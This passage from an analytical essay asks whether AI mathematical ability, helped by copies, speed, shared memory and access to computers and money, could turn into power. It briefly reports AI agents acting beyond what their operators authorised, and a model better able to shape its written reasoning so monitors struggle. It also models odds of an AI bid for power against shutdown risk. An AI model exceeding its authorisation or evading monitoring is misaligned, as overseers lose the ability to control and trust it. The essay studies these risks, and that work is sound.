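Another manuscript concerns multiplying matrices, the square tables of numbers that computers multiply constantly in graphics and AI. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for tables with n rows. The manuscript claims that the exponent can be lowered to 9/4, or arbitrarily close to it. The best proven bound in 2024 was about 2.371. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the improvement would cut three billion multiplications to one billion. But Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, notes that the proof shows only that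 such fast methods exist and doesn't give an algorithm.

Xie surveyed 38 of the 372 families, relying largely on AI readings of the manuscripts, and found many that prove something exists without constructing it. One search involves numbers around e³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, far beyond what any computer could work through. He did find one way to reuse a result within mathematics, combining a lemma from one manuscript with known methods to obtain a new limit on what certain simple circuits can compute. However, he chose famous problems and didn't systematically examine the families that improve existing bounds, where a practical method might be more likely to turn up.

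OpenAI's later results have the same limitation so far. On 26 October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability, the problem that the comment on Arbital compared to the oracle. The hypothesis holds that, for some fixed δ above zero, no method can solve a standard version of the problem with n variables in about 2^(δn) steps. If it is false, then for every δ, however small, some method is that fast, but it might beat existing methods only on impossibly large problems. OpenAI warned that practical improvements "will require significant further research", according to the Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.

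In November a committee of physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*) that the proof was a very important milestone but was unlikely to change how physicists work.

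By publishing the manuscripts, OpenAI gave up any advantage from keeping them secret, but it kept the model. It chose which problems to pose and which answers to release, though Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model generated some of the questions itself. If so, the model had already gone beyond Alice's one-bit oracle to the version that worried Bob. Infobae also reports that the Association for Human Mathematics saw the release as a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Any such power belongs to the company and may not last long. One of the October manuscripts claimed a proof of a much weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and about six weeks later Anthropic announced a proof of the full hypothesis.

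## What AI systems have that mathematicians did not

A mathematics-only system would lack abilities that every human mathematician has, but AI systems have advantages that no mathematician has had. Their operators can copy them, run them quickly, give them a shared memory, choose what they work on, and connect them to computers and bank accounts. The human record may therefore understate what AI systems could do, or what their owners could do with them.

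### Copies

In September 2026 OpenAI used thousands of copies of an unreleased model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the copies ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks step by step, in groups whose members could message each other. The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years for one person. The real total was probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems along the way.

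Mathematicians can't be copied, and this has probably delayed some results by decades. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious showstoppers but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. Copies of an AI system should help most with problems like this, where the approach is known but the work is enormous. They may help much less when a problem needs an idea that the model can't produce.

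Running many copies helps less if they fail for the same reasons. Suppose each attempt to convert mathematical skill into power has a 0.1 percent chance of success. If a thousand copies make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (999/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If they all do the same thing, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 0.1 percent.

Real copies are likely to fall somewhere between these extremes. For example, they might share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the task is beyond the model, and that otherwise each copy has a 1 percent chance of success. One attempt still succeeds one time in a thousand on average, but a thousand attempts now have only a 10 percent chance of producing at least one success, and a million would do no better.

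| How the thousand attempts are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent | 63% |
| Shared blind spot nine times in ten, otherwise independent | 10% |
| Ten independent groups of identical copies | 1% |
| All identical | 0.1% |

People at OpenAI deliberately created some of the variety among its agents. They asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and they encouraged the groups to try different approaches.

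The calculation also assumes that a failure does no harm to later attempts. This is nearly true of proofs, because a computer can reject a bad one and the next attempt can begin at once. But a failed bid for power tends to warn other people. Suppose a system makes one attempt at a time, and each has a 1/1000 chance of success and a 1/100 chance of getting the system shut down. The chance that success comes first is 1/11, or about 9 percent, no matter how many copies of the system are available to try.

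The Navier–Stokes result is also evidence only about solving problems. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes the problem as having "no clear practical value". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a more practical example. An Anthropic engineer asked the model Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, and it coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to produce one that starts up on a laptop. This is the company's own account of a single experiment, but a working operating system is at least easy to check.

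### A common memory

A mathematician needs years to learn what his colleagues know, and whatever he never wrote down is lost when he dies. Copies of a model all start with the same knowledge. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the model. After groups of agents had worked separately for some time, the company used its coding tool, Codex, to collect their most useful insights and pass them on.

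A single agent can also remember more than it used to. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window filled up, earlier models summarised what they had done, and the summary might omit why an attempted repair had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the company's flagship model in September 2026, describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes between windows and search earlier windows.

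But no agent can read everything that thousands of others write. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra can hold 1.05 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, so a model with that limit could hold less than 1/100,000 of their work at once. Some process has to select what each agent sees, and it can miss an important idea. A shared memory also makes attempts less independent, since agents that read the same notes may repeat the same mistake.

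### Speed and Amodei's limiting factors

If 10,000 agents wrote those 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, each averaged about 41 tokens a second, or perhaps 30 words, which is about ten times as fast as people speak. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

Speed helps less when a system has to wait for something else. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. He compared intelligence to pilots in an air force, where more pilots don't help much if the planes have run out (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024).

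*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator of his argument, lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are too complex to predict or control.
- People may resist a change, or a process may need their participation.
- Physical laws set hard limits.

Amodei thought greater intelligence would be useful despite these factors. BrothersJudd quotes him as writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but that he could think of hundreds of problems where a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress.

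Waiting limits how much faster thinking can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent thinking and half spent waiting for experiments and approvals. Making the thinking a hundred times faster cuts the project to 50.5 days. If 99 of the days are thinking, the same speedup cuts it to just under two days. Proving a theorem is close to the second case, while Blackett's work on convoys was closer to the first because he spent weeks persuading the Admiralty.

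Complexity can limit even a system that never has to wait. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Starting with measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, or ten doublings. If politics behaves the same way, a mathematician who became a thousand times better at predicting a country's politics might gain just as little.

People also slow mathematics down because they want to check and understand the results. The five physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof took about two weeks to accept it, and Mint quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" its 1,147-page written version. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he said Claude then "far outpaced me" and he was not yet expert in the parts it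 had worked out.

An AI system's owner may not need to understand a result to gain an advantage over rivals from it. If the system produces a method for breaking a cipher, the owner can test it on intercepted messages and use it the same day. Slow human checking therefore limits the growth of mathematical knowledge more than it limits the use of a secret result.

Since 2024, Amodei has said more about how fast AI is changing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. By November he was proposing laws that would include speed limits on this process, but in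 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

These statements are compatible with his five factors. Much AI research consists of writing and running programs, so it is closer to the project with 99 days of thinking, although it still has to wait for training runs to finish. The role of slow institutions seems to have changed. In 2024 Amodei listed human constraints among the things that would limit AI's effects, while in 2026 he worries that governments will be too slow to control it. Both can be true, because a government that is slow to approve new drugs may also be slow to notice new dangers.

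### Aims that other people choose

Most of SMPY's participants put family before work, Perelman turned down a million dollars, and Grothendieck resigned over his institute's military funding. AI systems don't need to share these preferences. When OpenAI decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, it took agents off the other Millennium problems and gave them new instructions.

Operators' ability to direct AI systems to seek power matters to the extent that human mathematicians lack power because they don't want it. Suppose one mathematician in ten seeks power, and one in a hundred of those succeeds. Then one mathematician in a thousand gains power. If operators directed every AI system to seek power, and the systems succeeded as often as ambitious mathematicians do, one in a hundred would gain it. That is ten times the rate for all mathematicians, but 99 percent of the systems would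 still fail, because changing their aims wouldn't remove the obstacles that ambitious mathematicians met.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a program to demonstrate that an attack works. OpenAI chose this restriction and can relax it for customers it trusts.

Training and instructions do not reliably determine a system's aims. Amodei acknowledges that in 2026 AI agents at more than one company acted beyond what their operators had authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also found that Astra is better at controlling its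 written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor.

Unreliable aims affect the two parts of the inertness assumption differently. They make a system less useful to its owner, who can't be sure it will do what he wants. But they also weaken the argument that a system wouldn't gain power for itself if nobody asked it to, since it might seek resources to complete a different task.

### Access to computers and money

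Mathematicians have often had to wait for other people to supply what they needed, as Rejewski waited for the French documents and Turing for typists. A model connected to a computer can often act on its own results immediately. Astra can fill in forms, update customer records, and install and test software.

AI systems are still slow and unreliable at some computer and business tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of work on an ordinary computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks, Astra scored 41.4 percent. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9 percent, according to Hindustan Times. The best models were improving quickly but were still far from a perfect score on that test.

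Trading firms have already adopted these models. John Crepezzi, who works on AI assistants at Jane Street, says in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was "a clear step forward" on tests of trading intuition. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists the trading and investment firms Jump Trading and Balyasny as users of Fable 5.2. An endorsement in a product announcement is weak evidence, and neither source shows that a model made money by itself. Still, a model used by an established firm can start with data and capital that Simons needed years to assemble.

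But the firm owns the money and can cut off the model's access. This is what *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* calls granted power, like a junior trader's authority to spend the firm's capital. Patel's account therefore applies to AI systems about as well as it does to people, as long as the systems use only the access they have been given.

Computer security is the main exception, because someone who finds a flaw in a system may be able to break in by skill alone. The access may not last, since the owner can repair the flaw or disconnect the machine. But this is probably the most direct way for an abstract skill to produce control over something in the world, so it matters that the same models are now very good at both mathematics and security.

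### GPT-6 Astra's combined record

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. It is also the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

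The FrontierMath score should be read with caution because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, according to a disclosure by Epoch AI relayed by Vellum, a software company. But OpenAI says Astra has also helped prove a new result, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, which improves on a recent bound of 240 by the mathematician Julia Stadlmann.

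OpenAI trained Astra on what the system card calls "diverse datasets", not on mathematics alone. The model that solved Navier–Stokes could read stored web pages and run programs. *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reports that in May OpenAI also credited a general-purpose model with disproving an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. So the inertness assumption does not describe the strongest mathematical systems of 2026.

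Operators could give a mathematics-only system some of the advantages that other AI systems have over human mathematicians. They could run thousands of copies at high speed and choose every problem, which would make the system more likely to find a solution their rivals lacked. If they connected it to bank accounts or the internet, it would no longer be mathematics-only.

Astra's example is not enough to show that learning mathematics made it good at finding security flaws, because both skills could have the same cause. TechSpot explains that AI companies increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can grade as pass or fail, such as writing proofs and programs. More training of this kind, on more powerful computers, could improve both skills even if neither helped the other.

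Comparing several models helps only a little. The figures below come from OpenAI's announcement. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ExploitGym | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 42.4% | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 28.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 30.3% | 18.1% |
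| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 22.0% | 26.9% |

Across these five models, mathematics correlates with security at about 0.93 and with business tasks at about 0.5. The correlation with security depends almost entirely on Astra at the top and Opus 5 at the bottom. The other three models show no clear pattern, and GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Fable 5 at security despite being worse at mathematics. The models also differ in size, training data and much else.

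A developer could test whether extra mathematics improves a model's security skills by training two models identically, except that one gets more mathematics in place of some unrelated material. If that model did better at security, the mathematics would be the likely reason. Even this would show only that mathematics helps a model that already knows about software, which a mathematics-only system would not.

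The newest models suggest that strength in some fields doesn't guarantee strength in related ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields including quantitative trading, cybersecurity and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering.
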